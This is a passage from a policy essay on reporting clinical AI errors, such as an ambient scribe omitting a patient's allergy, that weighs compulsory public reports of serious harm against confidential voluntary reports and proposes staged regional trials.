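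A safe harbor could therefore apply only if the clinic reported promptly, preserved the records, and told the woman that the scribe had omitted her allergy. It would protect the clinic's analysis and the employee who wrote it, but not the original draft or the vendor's record of earlier complaints, which the woman could use to seek compensation.

Clearer rules might help even without new protections. Popa, Gîndac and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*, surveyed 109 people in one Romanian medical network, including clinicians, managers, lawyers and IT staff. On average, they correctly answered 11.6 of 20 questions about responsibility for AI errors, and only about a quarter were familiar with the EU's AI Act. People who knew more about the rules were more confident that they could explain and report an AI error (a correlation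 of 0.49, or 0.41 after adjusting for their jobs). But confident people may have taken more interest in the rules, and the survey didn't test whether they reported more errors.

### A duty for serious harm and confidentiality for the rest

A common compromise would make reports of serious harm compulsory and public, and keep other reports voluntary and confidential. Many industries already divide compulsory and voluntary reporting in roughly this way. Patients would learn something about the worst events, and a doctor who caught a missing allergy could report it without fear.

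The compulsory channel would collect far fewer reports than the voluntary one. In the earlier example of 100 hospitals, an ambient scribe omitted 25 allergies a week, and doctors reported one in ten omissions. If 1% of the omissions caused serious harm, there would be about 13 serious injuries a year (25 × 0.01 × 52) and about 130 voluntary reports (2.5 × 52). If the new law made staff so nervous that they filed half as many voluntary reports, the system would lose 65 of those reports a year and gain at most 13 compulsory ones.

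Each of those 13 would still matter more than any single voluntary report, because it concerns an injured patient who may be owed an explanation. But the voluntary reports would probably reveal the pattern sooner, so the law shouldn't discourage them. It could protect them by placing the duty to report publicly on hospitals and vendors as organizations and leaving employees' names out of the register.

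The boundary between the channels would be harder to protect, because a hospital that wanted to avoid publicity could classify the penicillin reaction as an ordinary drug reaction and leave out the scribe. The duty to report should therefore apply whenever an AI tool may have contributed, and the regulator should compare a sample of medical records with the reports. The regulator could also accept a short first report and let the hospital add the cause later, as Wei and Heim suggest for severe incidents.

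Confidential reports can also matter after a serious injury. Suppose doctors had privately reported 12 missing allergies before the woman took the penicillin. Doctors may stop reporting if her lawyer can obtain their names and accounts, but if everything stays secret, she can't show that anyone knew about the fault. The body that collects the reports could publish a warning about the product as soon as it saw the pattern, without naming the doctors or their hospitals. The woman could then show that the vendor and the clinic had received it.

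A country could test the compromise by introducing the duty in some regions a year before the others. Independent reviewers would look for serious AI-related injuries in both groups of regions. Researchers would then compare the share of those injuries that hospitals reported, and check whether voluntary reports became fewer or less detailed. They should judge success by the injuries that reviewers find, as the data breach study judged it by consumers' complaints.

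Publication should be tested separately, since a duty to report might work just as well if only the regulator read the reports. Some regions with the duty could name the product involved in each event and publish the vendor's response, while others published only yearly totals. If vendors corrected faults faster in the regions with full publication, and staff there kept reporting near misses, that would support making the reports public. The researchers should also ask injured patients whether anyone told them that AI was involved and whether they could get the records they needed to seek compensation.
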